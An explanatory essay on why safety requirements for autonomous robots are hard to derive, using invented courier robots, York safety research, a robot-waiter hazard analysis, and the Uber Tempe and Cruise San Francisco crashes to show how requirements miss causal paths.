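# Why safety requirements for autonomous robots are hard to derive

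## The claim, the argument for it and the terms it uses

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts in the physical world without a person supervising it in detail. Examples include robot cars, delivery robots and drones. Before engineers let such a machine work among people, they write down what it must and must never do to avoid harming anyone. These statements are its safety requirements. They guide the design, the choice of parts, the tests and usually the decision about whether the robot is fit for use.

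Safety requirements are harder to get right for autonomous robots than for most machines. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, a technical report from the University of York, explain that engineers know what harm looks like but don't know all the ways it can happen. A robot may therefore meet every listed requirement and still hurt someone in a way that nobody listed.

Safety requirements are hard to derive for robots that work in open surroundings, such as a street, a field or somebody's kitchen. The problem doesn't arise for a robot in an assembly plant, which *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) classes as automated rather than autonomous, because strict control of its surroundings makes all of its behaviour predictable.

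### Two courier robots

Alexander and colleagues begin with two invented delivery robots. One is carrying books, greetings cards and groceries through the suburbs, keeping to the speed limit and giving way to other drivers. A loud, garish ice-cream van comes round the corner with an object on its roof whose shape roughly matches a surface-to-air missile or a tank gun. The robot takes emergency evasive action, swerving across the opposite lane, over the grass verge and through a garden fence. The crash badly damages the robot but injures no one.

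The other courier is on a fast road through a city on a cold day, scanning for ice. A careless driver ahead hits another car and starts a pile-up. To escape, the courier plans to leave the road and skid to a halt just short of a large crowd of children in heavy coats. It adjusts its driving for grass as it crosses the edge, but the grass is white and powdery, and the wheels don't grip properly. With its brakes locked, the robot keeps sliding towards the children, flashing its warning lights. The story ends before any impact, as one child drops a sledge.

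No part breaks before things go wrong in either story. The courier in the snow does what its designers built it to do, and its plan would have worked on bare grass. The designers had considered ice but not snow. Alexander and colleagues call this oversight "hopefully unrealistic", and it surely is, since any engineer from a cold country would think of snow. The example is useful because readers can see the gap at once, but the worry is about similar gaps that nobody can see yet.

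### Harm, hazard and causal path

Harm is the easy term. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft international standards, defines it as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. For the courier in the snow, the harm to avoid is an injured child. (A broken fence counts as well, so the courier that fled the van did do harm.)

Engineers define "hazard" in more than one way. ISO/IEC defines it as any potential source of harm, which would include the snow, the pile-up and the courier's own mass. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines it more narrowly as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are as bad as they can be. By that definition, the courier is in a hazardous state as soon as it cannot stop, whether or not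 anyone is in its way. Here, "hazard" means a state of the robot and its surroundings together from which harm can follow. The hazard in this case is that the courier is sliding towards people and can neither stop nor steer clear. It need not end in harm, because the children may jump aside.

A hazard is also different from its causes. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts against listing "brake failure" as a hazard, because they would already be settling on one cause and may overlook others. The lack of a snow model in the courier's software is also a cause.

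A causal path is the sequence of conditions, events and decisions that ends in a harm. In the story, snow settles on the verge, a driver crashes, the courier leaves the road, its control software assumes the verge has the grip of grass, the wheels lock without slowing it, and children happen to be in its way. The courier would have driven past if there had been no pile-up, and would have stopped before reaching the children if there had been no snow. Other causal paths can lead to the same harm. A diesel spill or a layer of wet leaves could make the same plan fail, and a path through a different fault might not involve the verge at all.

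### High-level and derived requirements

A high-level safety requirement is a statement about the world that must hold. Alexander and colleagues give the example that the robot must not touch any human while moving above a certain speed. Engineers cannot build that directly, so they break it down into derived requirements that a designer can implement. An example from the same report is that the robot must send a maximum-braking command to each wheel motor within 0.1 seconds of detecting a solid object that it may not damage and that is on course for a collision in 2 seconds.

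The courier in the snow could meet this derived requirement exactly and still hit the children. A little mechanics shows why. Suppose it detects them T seconds before impact at its present speed v, and the brakes act after a delay of t seconds. It then has a distance vT in which to stop. It uses up vt before the brakes act and v²/(2μg) afterwards, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and ground and g is the acceleration due to gravity. So it stops in time only if

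v ≤ 2μg(T − t).

With T at 2 seconds and t at 0.1 seconds, a friction coefficient of 0.5 lets the courier stop from about 67 km/h. A coefficient of 0.2 lowers the limit to about 27 km/h. Both coefficients are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of grass or snow. The braking requirement is worded the same in both cases, but it ensures safety only if the ground grips about as well as its writers assumed.

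Engineers call such a supposition a domain assumption, meaning a statement about the surroundings that must be true for a system that meets its specification to be safe. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) discuss a case similar to the courier's in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. A robot car must keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to react if it brakes suddenly, and engineers calculate that distance from assumed braking performance and road friction. Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to validate those assumptions and record them in the safety case, which is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

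### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. NASA describes it as proving that the system complies with each "shall" statement in the requirements. Validation means checking that a system built to the specification does what people need in the real world. In NASA's terms, the system must accomplish its intended purpose in the intended environment.

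Testers would verify the courier by putting it on an icy track, timing the braking command, and comparing the result with the specified 0.1 seconds. They might validate it by running it through a real winter. Some engineers apply the word "validation" to the specification rather than to the finished machine. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary from York, defines validation as evaluating whether a specification is correct. In the Centre's companion guidance, *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements*, the aim is to show that the requirements are a sufficient description of safe behaviour. This kind of validation can begin before anyone builds the robot, for example when somebody from a snowy city reads the courier's list of road surfaces and notices that one is missing.

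The snow story is a failure of validation on either usage, as Alexander and colleagues put it, because the specification did not fit the world, even though the courier may well have matched it perfectly.

### How engineers normally derive the requirements

Methods differ in their details, but they share a sequence, and the courier can go through it.

Engineers start with the harms and the people who might suffer them, here pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. They then describe the conditions in which the robot is meant to work, which car engineers call the operational design domain. For the courier, these might be city and suburban roads, by day and night, in dry, wet or icy weather.

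Analysts look for hazards within that description. Hawkins and colleagues have them write each dangerous scenario as a combination of what the robot is doing, the relevant state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. For instance, the courier is following a fast road, a pile-up blocks the lane, and the courier leaves the road. Leveson and Thomas turn a hazard into a high-level requirement simply by inverting the condition, so that "the courier is moving towards a person and cannot stop or steer clear" becomes "the courier must always be able to stop, or steer clear, before it reaches a person".

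Analysts next ask how the courier could violate that requirement. For example, ice could lengthen its stopping distance, its sensors could detect people too late, or the braking command could reach the wheels too slowly. They write a derived requirement for each cause: a lower speed when the road may be icy, a minimum range for detecting people, and a maximum delay for the command. They then divide these requirements among the parts of the robot, often through several levels from the vehicle down to single components, and at each level they must check that the new wording keeps the intent of the level above. After engineers design the system, testers, or mathematicians working on a model of the system, check each requirement at its own level.

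The sequence is a loop in practice. Under the ISO/IEC guide, engineers estimate the risk from each hazard, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, and keep reducing it until it is tolerable. Some risk always remains, which the guide calls residual risk. A discovery late in the design can also send analysts back to the list of hazards.

Someone has to include snow near the beginning, either in the description of the surroundings or in the list of causes. Otherwise the later stages may never add it, in which case there will be no requirement about snow, and so no design for it and no test of it. Hawkins and colleagues similarly conclude that if engineers fail to identify a scenario, nobody assesses it, so nobody puts a safeguard in place.

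Researchers disagree, even within the University of York, about how badly autonomy upsets this sequence. The university's *1.3 Defining safety requirements* anticipates that engineers will in most cases use essentially standard approaches to writing requirements. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that the existing safety processes still apply but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. Alexander, who helped to write both the 2015 report and the 2026 guidance, is among the more worried.

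### The argument in steps

The 2015 report makes its case in running prose. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it comes to this.

1. Engineers can name the harms, but they cannot list every path that leads to them. This is false of a robot whose surroundings engineers control completely, which is why the factory robot falls outside the argument. It would be false of the courier too if some method of analysis could find every path, and Leveson and Thomas come close to claiming one: on their account, their method ensures that the analysis "includes all potential causal factors in losses". The step would also lose its force if engineers could block all the paths without listing them, say by holding the courier to a speed from which it can stop on the slipperiest ground it could ever meet.

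2. Past experience does not complete the list, because robots go into new surroundings and take on new jobs. Alexander and colleagues point out that autonomous robots are neither humans nor traditional software, so lessons from either may not carry over. They expect unfamiliar uses as well, such as crawlers that look for earthquake survivors. Repurposing an existing robot for tasks beyond its original safety limits is among the difficulties that *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) lists. Accident records could refute this step. Suppose that nearly every harm done by robots in a new city or a new trade had a cause already on file, from human drivers, older machines or earlier deployments. Experience would then be completing the list after all. The files would have to cover non-mission tasks too, meaning whatever a robot must handle to stay safe although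 it is no part of its job.

3. Analysts find mainly what their method points them to. If a method directs attention to broken parts, its users will tend to find broken parts, and snow on a verge is not one. A fair trial would give several teams the same robot and different methods. If their lists agreed, and years of operation then added nothing of importance to them, the choice of method would matter little and this step would be wrong.

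4. Requirements-based testing checks the robot against the list. In such testing the written requirements decide what testers try and what counts as a pass. The step is close to being true by definition, so only evidence about practice could upset it. One would have to show that testers who work from the requirements regularly come upon dangers that no requirement mentions, and report them.

5. So passing these tests does not show that the robot is safe, and the list itself needs testing. Someone who accepts the other four steps could still resist if there were separate grounds for trusting the list, for instance a long record of safe operation in the same surroundings.

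The conclusion follows mainly from steps 1 and 4. If the list is incomplete and the tests are based on it, the tests will tend to have the same gaps. Steps 2 and 3 address the objection that engineers will fill the gaps, either from experience or by analysis. If either step is false for a particular robot, its list could be completed, and the conclusion fails for that robot.

Even given this conclusion, requirements-based testing is still useful, since that is how engineers would catch a braking command that arrives late. Alexander and colleagues propose complementing it with a measure of how wide a range of external situations the tests have covered.

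In step 5, "safe" means free from risk that is not tolerable, which is how the ISO/IEC guide defines safety. The size of a risk does not depend on whether anyone has noticed it. ISO/IEC also note that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and they correct this to protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm. By that corrected standard, a courier that passed every test for ice was safe even while it slid towards the children, because nobody had recognized snow as a hazard.

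## Known harms and the unlisted paths that lead to them

Step 1 of the argument is that engineers cannot list every path to a known harm. One way to test this is to start with a single harm, work backwards by asking what must have happened just before, and look for the stage at which nobody could list all the answers.

In an example from Alexander and colleagues, the harm is a robot car hitting a pedestrian. The car skids and can hit either three mannequins or one pedestrian. Its software cannot distinguish people from lifelike statues, so the car hits the pedestrian to avoid the three mannequins.

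### Working backwards from the impact

When a moving car hits a person, either the car could no longer have avoided the person, or it could have and did not. These two cases cover every such collision, but only because they are so general.

Suppose the car could not avoid anyone because it was skidding. A car skids when its braking and steering need more grip than the ground provides, so either the car needed too much grip or the ground provided too little. Physics makes this list of two causes complete as well. The designers control how much grip the car needs, through its speed and how hard it brakes and turns, but they do not control how much the ground provides. Snow, ice, gravel from a building site and plums fallen from a roadside tree all reduce it. Anyone can add to this list of things that reduce grip, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that it was complete.

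Engineers can avoid part of the difficulty by writing the requirement in terms of grip, whatever lowers it, which is better than listing road surfaces. But the car must then determine the grip on a surface before relying on it, and the courier in the snow could measure it only once its wheels were on the verge.

*Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) divides an autonomous system's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. If the car could have avoided the person, at least one of these four activities must have gone wrong. In the mannequin example, we can assume the cameras picked up all four figures and the wheels turned as commanded. The mistake was in understanding, because the software counted all four figures as people. Its decision then followed from a rule many people would accept, which is to hit as few people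 as possible.

The list of four activities is complete, but covering "understanding" would require another endless list of things that software might mistake for people, such as mannequins, scarecrows, posters and reflections in shop windows.

The software can even classify every figure correctly and still hit the pedestrian. Suppose it gives each of the three mannequins a probability p of being human and the pedestrian a probability q, and steers to hit the fewest people on average. It will hit the pedestrian whenever 3p > q. If q is 0.9, the car avoids her only when p is below 0.3. At p = 0.4, the car would hit her even though a tester would mark all four figures as correctly classified, since the software rates each mannequin as probably not human and the pedestrian as very probably human. With nine mannequins, p would have to be below 0.1 for the car to avoid her. An engineer could easily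 write a requirement about this after imagining a car that skids towards a row of mannequins, but has no obvious reason to write one before then.

Engineers can complete the upper levels of a backward analysis because logic or physics determines how the possibilities divide there, but the lower levels depend on what happens to be in the street.

### Paths on which nothing breaks

Causes that begin with a broken part are easier to list. A car has a finite number of parts, and its designers already have a list of them, so an engineer can go through it and ask how each part might fail. A brake pipe, for example, can leak, burst or block. The engineer may still miss some causes, because parts sometimes fail in new ways.

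Engineers often organise such an analysis as a fault tree. They put the harm at the top and the events that could cause it beneath, joined by "and" if all of them are needed and by "or" if any one is enough. They repeat this for each event until they reach failures whose rates they know, such as a stuck valve, and then calculate the probability of the harm. Suppose a courier robot has two independent brake circuits, either of which can stop it, and each fails on one trip in 10,000. Both then fail together on one trip in 100 million.

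In the snow story, both circuits work. Suppose the courier has to swerve onto a snowy verge near people on one trip in a million. The true chance that it cannot stop is then about a hundred times the figure from the tree, and more reliable brakes would not reduce it. The notation would allow an engineer to add snow to the tree, but snow is not a failure, and at each branch the analyst asks what would have to fail for the event above to happen.

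Snow on the verge is a triggering condition, a circumstance that makes a fault-free system behave dangerously. Car engineers have a separate standard for such dangers, ISO 21448. Triggering conditions can be combinations of ordinary things, such as shop mannequins, slippery roads and people standing near shops, none of which anyone would list as a hazard by itself.

Machine learning makes it harder to tell whether a part is working as specified. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, point out that nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian is. A detector therefore learns from examples that people have labelled, and the same person may label the same example differently at different times. In one experiment the paper cites, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average only 81% of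 their labels matched, though pedestrians in photographs are probably easier to label than web pages. If a detector misses someone crouching in the rain, it may be unclear whether it has failed or is working as its makers built it. Shahbeigi and Hawkins favour partial specifications, with monitoring during operation to cover what the specifications leave out.

### When the machine makes the decisions

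Osborne and colleagues compare how accidents arise in conventional and autonomous systems. In a conventional system, a person uses sensor data to understand the situation and decide what to do. If software makes a decision, it applies rules that a person wrote in advance, and someone is usually watching it. Safety engineers therefore treat bad decisions as a problem of human behaviour and address them through training, procedures and supervision. In an autonomous system, the software interprets the situation itself and chooses an action that nobody specified during design, so engineers have to analyse bad decisions as a technical problem, along with the rest of the machine.

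The change also removes the person who copes with the unexpected. A van driver recognises snow on the grass whether or not the firm's manual mentions it. Osborne and colleagues argued in 2022 that machines generalise poorly to situations nobody anticipated, and that this may open up a large new set of causes of harm. The gap between machines and people may have narrowed since then.

Decision Safety Analysis is their method of searching for those causes. Analysts identify the features of the surroundings that matter to a task, find the points where the robot must make a decision, and list its options. They then examine each option against both the true state of the world and the state recorded in the robot's model of it. Where the outcome is hazardous, they write a requirement to prevent it.

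Osborne and colleagues tried this on small robots that deliver packages in a three-storey university building. When a robot travels along a corridor, there may or may not be a blind corner ahead, the robot's model may or may not show one, and the robot can carry on, slow down, take another route or stop. That makes 16 combinations, of which the published extract covers 14. In one, the model lacks a corner that exists, and taking another route is safe, but only by luck. In another, the model shows a corner that isn't there, and stopping may be unsafe because the robot halts suddenly for no visible reason. The resulting requirements include slowing to 0.25 metres per second at blind corners.

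The table is complete for one feature, but analysts still have to choose which features to include, and a single feature can cover several different cases. Osborne and colleagues note that a bag left against a desk can create a temporary blind corner. The building's computer system can enforce low speeds at permanent corners, but it would miss that one. Analysts also cannot include every feature they can think of. Each extra yes-or-no feature multiplies the number of rows by four, since it can be true or false in the world and true or false in the model. Ten features and four options make about 4.2 million rows.

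The method produced 32 safety requirements. As a check, Osborne and colleagues ran a more exhaustive analysis, which took 834 lines and added no further requirements for the robots. This suggests that the method is efficient, but it is weaker evidence that the requirements are complete, because both analyses used the same diagrams of the robots' tasks and would have missed anything the diagrams left out. Osborne and colleagues warn that analysts could miss critical interactions if the description of the surroundings is incomplete. They had also tried the method only in a building whose surroundings people could control.

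### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what happened from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

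| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Software's prediction or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
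| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency detected, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plan for gradual slowing |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car detected the woman in good time and tracked her until it hit her, but its software never labelled her a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. Without that record it could not detect that she was moving, so it often registered her as standing still while she walked steadily across the road.

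The designers had also made no provision for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Their software did not assign such people the goal of crossing. It could still predict a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

By the time the software detected an emergency, gentle braking could not have prevented the crash. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres, so they had made the software wait one second before braking. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, although no alert told her to. If the situation was still dangerous, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, which is what it did. The operator had been looking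 down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before impact.

NTSB investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure. An analyst who looks only for failures would therefore miss this kind of path to harm.

The Uber crash is weaker evidence that nobody could have listed the path to harm. Uber's fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company trained them for it, partly with motorised dummies. The NTSB says that Uber should have anticipated the danger. People in the company knew about it, but the software's design did not account for it. The combination of changing labels, erased history and a one-second delay was harder to foresee.

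Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite this crash as a notable failure of safety requirements. The NTSB, however, named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It added that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, overseen its operators poorly and done too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. It traced all of this to the company's safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

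These explanations are compatible, because Uber relied on the operator to make up for what the software could not do while making it less likely that she would. About five months before the crash, the company cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. On the trip that ended in the crash, she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The company had neither a safety division nor a manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of road testing. An engineer who works backwards from the impact has to count all of these as causes, but would not find any of them by going through a list of the car's parts or the road's features.

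The street may also have contributed. The median had X-shaped brick paving that looked like a footpath, and signs telling people not to cross there. The NTSB could not establish how the woman had reached the median. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber had arranged to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supported Volvo's result.

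### Blocking the last step

Volvo's result suggests a way around step 1. An emergency brake works regardless of how the car came to be heading for someone. Different paths to a collision injury end in the same conditions, with the robot moving, near the person, and carrying enough energy to do damage. Engineers may not need to know the paths if they limit the robot's speed and force, keep it at a distance from people, and make it stop when in doubt.

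This works very well for some machines. At 0.25 metres per second, a robot on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.2 stops within 2 centimetres once its brakes act, and a delay of 0.1 seconds adds only another 2.5 centimetres. It hardly matters whether the floor is wet or has flour spilled on it. Light machines benefit similarly. A 5-kilogram robot moving at a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second carries about 6 joules, while a two-tonne car at 45 mph carries about 400,000.

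A fence can do the same for a heavy factory arm. If opening the gate cuts the power, people are safe from a programming error, a worn joint and whatever else might make the arm swing unexpectedly. The designers must still make sure that the switch works and that nobody is inside when the arm starts, but that is a much shorter list. (A slow, light robot can still trip someone or block a fire exit, and limiting its force does not help with either.)

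The same approach has much greater drawbacks on a public road. At 45 mph, with a friction coefficient of 0.2, a car needs more than 100 metres to stop. If designers allowed for the slipperiest ground the car might ever meet, they would have to limit it to well below the speed of other traffic.

After the crash, Uber moved partly in this direction. It resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two operators in each car and Volvo's braking left on. It removed the one-second delay and let the software brake hard even when that would only soften an impact. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. The lower speed may be part of the reason, so this result does not show that the delay would be unnecessary at 45 mph.

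Uber also changed the software to keep an object's history when the object's label changed, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. According to the company's own simulation, a later version would have recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. These changes address a path to harm that is now well known.

Engineers must also decide what should trigger the block. A rule to keep away from people does not work if the software fails to recognise a person. They can avoid that problem by applying the rule to every object, but then the car may brake for drifting steam or a plastic bag, the kind of false alarm that worried Uber.

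The safety of stopping also depends on the surroundings, so "stop when in doubt" is not always a safe rule. Osborne and colleagues give the example of a passenger shuttle at a roundabout. Entering in front of a cyclist is obviously dangerous, but if the shuttle brakes suddenly when there is no cyclist, the vehicle behind may run into it.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A crash on 2 October 2023 shows how a measure meant to limit risk can add to an injury. Koopman (2024) reconstructed it in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports commissioned by the robotaxi company Cruise. An empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. The light changed and both cars set off. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She had cleared the robotaxi's lane when oncoming traffic blocked her way, and she stopped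 in front of the Nissan, which hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

The robotaxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, with her underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped again 8.8 seconds after the impact.

Cruise's engineers intended the pullover as a safety measure that would bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that lowers the risk of a further crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk in this condition need not be minimal. California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury", as quoted in a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator.

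The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash for Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that led the car to drive on: it failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about its own position. Fox Business calls these technical failures, but according to Koopman, Exponent identified no failure of hardware or software. Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond defects to functional insufficiencies, which are limits of a design that works as built but is not good enough for the situation.

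Some Cruise staff thought no one could have listed this path in advance. They called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an event, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Their view is understandable, since few people would write down that another car might knock a pedestrian over from the next lane.

Koopman argues that the engineers did not need to foresee the exact sequence. The woman might equally have noticed the Nissan and run back across the robotaxi's lane. A rule to slow down when traffic has trapped someone in the next lane would cover both cases. The software had enough information to apply such a rule. Nearly five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its predictions for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. The robotaxi would still have missed her completely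 if it had begun braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact.

General safeguards did help in this crash. The robotaxi braked just before impact because its software detected something in the road ahead, even though it had lost track of the woman as a pedestrian. Later, her trapped body made a wheel spin, and the car responded to the loss of traction by slowing to a stop. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Probably nobody designed that response with a trapped pedestrian in mind. So safeguards can block harm on a path that nobody listed, although here they worked late and only in part.

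Koopman argues that after a collision, an autonomous car should stay where it is until a person has assessed the scene remotely. Cruise's remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. If it had waited for them, it probably would not have dragged the pedestrian.

Such a rule would need exceptions, though, because a car may come to rest on a railway crossing, next to a burning vehicle or in front of a fire engine. San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for stranded cars that blocked traffic and emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that this criticism encouraged the design that made the car move off so quickly. Someone would have to anticipate each exception, and the car would have to recognise it when it arose.

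## Why new environments and new uses leave requirements out

Uber's operators had often met people crossing away from crosswalks, but the company failed to build that experience into the software. Step 2 of the argument is about dangers nobody has experience with, because the robot is in new surroundings or has a new job. Engineers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory ran into this problem in 2011 while analysing a robot that only had to serve drinks.

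### The robot waiter

*Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes a hazard analysis of a robot waiter that existed only as a design. The robot would watch for a customer's gesture, take an order, fetch the drink from the bar, deliver it and ask whether everything was satisfactory. Dogramadzi and colleagues were helping to write ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots that includes a list of common hazards, and they hoped to find more to add.

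The team broke this job into smaller tasks and went through them with six guide words from a method called SHARD. Guide words are prompts that analysts apply to each element of a design. "Omission" means that the robot doesn't do something it should, and "commission" that it does something it shouldn't. "Early" and "late" cover timing. "Coarse" means that a value is impossible, and "subtle" that it is possible but wrong.

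If the arm doesn't move when the robot tries to pick up a drink, the customer goes without, but nobody is hurt. If the arm drives into the table, it can damage itself and knock over other drinks, so the team wrote a requirement for proximity sensors on the arm. If the grip is too weak, the cup may slip out at the bar, or later over the floor. These results are useful and similar to those from an analysis of an ordinary machine.

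Over six sessions, however, the discussion kept drifting away from the guide words. To judge how bad a failure would be, the team had to know what the robot might run into, because a robot that crosses the room too fast could knock over either a chair or a child. The guide words helped the team find a comprehensive range of errors inside the robot, but did not help it identify what else was in the room. The analysis included only the outside things already in the task description, such as the customer, the bar and the drinks.

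A later paper by Harper, a member of the team, and Caleb-Solly, *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2021), gives examples of what such an analysis leaves out, including holes in the floor, children who aren't there to order drinks, and guide dogs. The laboratory had already tried its own method, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, which starts from the surroundings instead. In under two hours, four people from outside the original team used it to record dangers that included wet floors, broken glass and a doorstep that could make the robot fall on someone.

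The waiter study is weak evidence by itself. Its authors were the only analysts, covered only part of the design, and then proposed their own method as the remedy. They also noticed the gap while using the guide words, so the guide words did not completely confine their thinking. But they found the same gap in other people's published work. One analysis of a robot that helps people stand and walk, and that can drive itself across a room to its user, recorded no hazards from anything in the room that was unrelated to the task.

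### Mission and non-mission tasks

Dogramadzi and colleagues used this experience to distinguish mission tasks from non-mission tasks. A mission task is one the robot must perform to do its job, while a non-mission task is anything else it must do to stay ready for work and avoid causing harm. For the waiter, taking an order is a mission task and keeping clear of a guide dog is a non-mission task.

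They also describe non-mission tasks as those that handle unexpected encounters, which engineers could foresee but which don't happen often. This can differ from the description based on the job. A waiter in a crowded café has to avoid chairs on every trip, though no customer asks for that. The job-based description is more useful here because engineers usually begin with the job when they write requirements.

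The team claims that non-mission tasks may be the great majority of what an autonomous robot has to do, though this was an impression from the sessions, not a count. Another project at the laboratory gives a rough idea of the proportions. A student designed a robot to guide elderly people around a care home, a job with four main steps, and listed more than 50 things the robot might meet, including full-height mirrors, carpet edges, spilt beads, people on stretchers and children who treat the robot as a toy. The student brainstormed the list without visiting a care home, and a visit would probably have made it longer.

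Still, comparing the number of steps with the number of objects is unfair, because a single task, such as "avoid anything solid", would cover dozens of entries, though not the mirrors or the beads. The proportion depends on how finely one divides the tasks, so counting probably can't settle it. Step 2 relies only on the weaker claim that a description of the robot's job leaves out much of what the robot must handle.

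The distinction also gives the team a way to separate automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic machine performs only mission tasks. Either its designers arrange its surroundings so that nothing else can come up, as they do for a driverless railway, or a person supervises and deals with whatever does. An autonomous machine has neither kind of help. In between, the more non-mission tasks a machine must handle by itself, the more autonomous it is. (On this scale, a robotaxi with remote staff to help it is less autonomous than one without.)

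### Why experience carries over badly

Engineers can learn from the people who used to do a robot's job and from the software in older machines, but Alexander and colleagues doubt that either is a good guide to the robot's safety requirements.

Records of human driving mostly show what goes wrong, such as tiredness, drink and distraction. They contain little about what drivers get right without thinking. Alexander and colleagues imagine a courier robot that reacts to an ambulance by moving to ram it. A firm that hires van drivers has no reason to write a rule against ramming ambulances, and its accident files are unlikely to show the need for one.

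There is some evidence that robotaxis and human drivers cause different problems. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. According to Waymo's own data, its cars cause far fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers do. CNN found that they also disrupt emergency services and have close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. If both are right, the cars avoid many of the harms in existing records but cause some that no one would have expected from those records.

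The record of older machines is also misleading because it contains few non-mission failures. Harper and Caleb-Solly point out that engineers often overlook non-mission interactions, and that human operators or controlled surroundings usually make up for the oversight. An engineer who relies on this record will therefore underestimate how much operators did to prevent such failures.

A new use adds to the difficulty because the analysts may not know the place where the robot will work. When the Bristol laboratory analysed a search-and-rescue robot, nobody on the project knew enough about rescue work to be confident about the hazards. The care-home robot had been easier, since most people know what is in a home. A firefighter could have helped with the rescue robot. But Alexander and colleagues also consider machines such as monitors that stay at high altitude for very long periods, and there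 may not be anyone with experience of that work to ask.

The trouble with the rescue robot is a direct observation, but from only one small project. Alexander and colleagues offer no data for their broader claim that experience transfers poorly. They call the combination of new technology and new use a classic difficulty for analysis, which is plausible, but if the difficulty is that familiar, some measurements of it should exist. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar view from a series of workshops, where participants saw the lack of clear requirements for new kinds of autonomous system as a significant bottleneck, but this is also expert opinion. None of these works compares a robot's accidents in a new city with the causes already recorded.

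### Keeping the robot to known conditions

A robot's makers might avoid unknown surroundings by limiting its operational design domain (the stated conditions in which it is meant to work) and analysing only those conditions. For a robotaxi, the domain might specify a map area, road types, a top speed, service hours and weather. It can also include things the robot depends on, such as a mobile connection.

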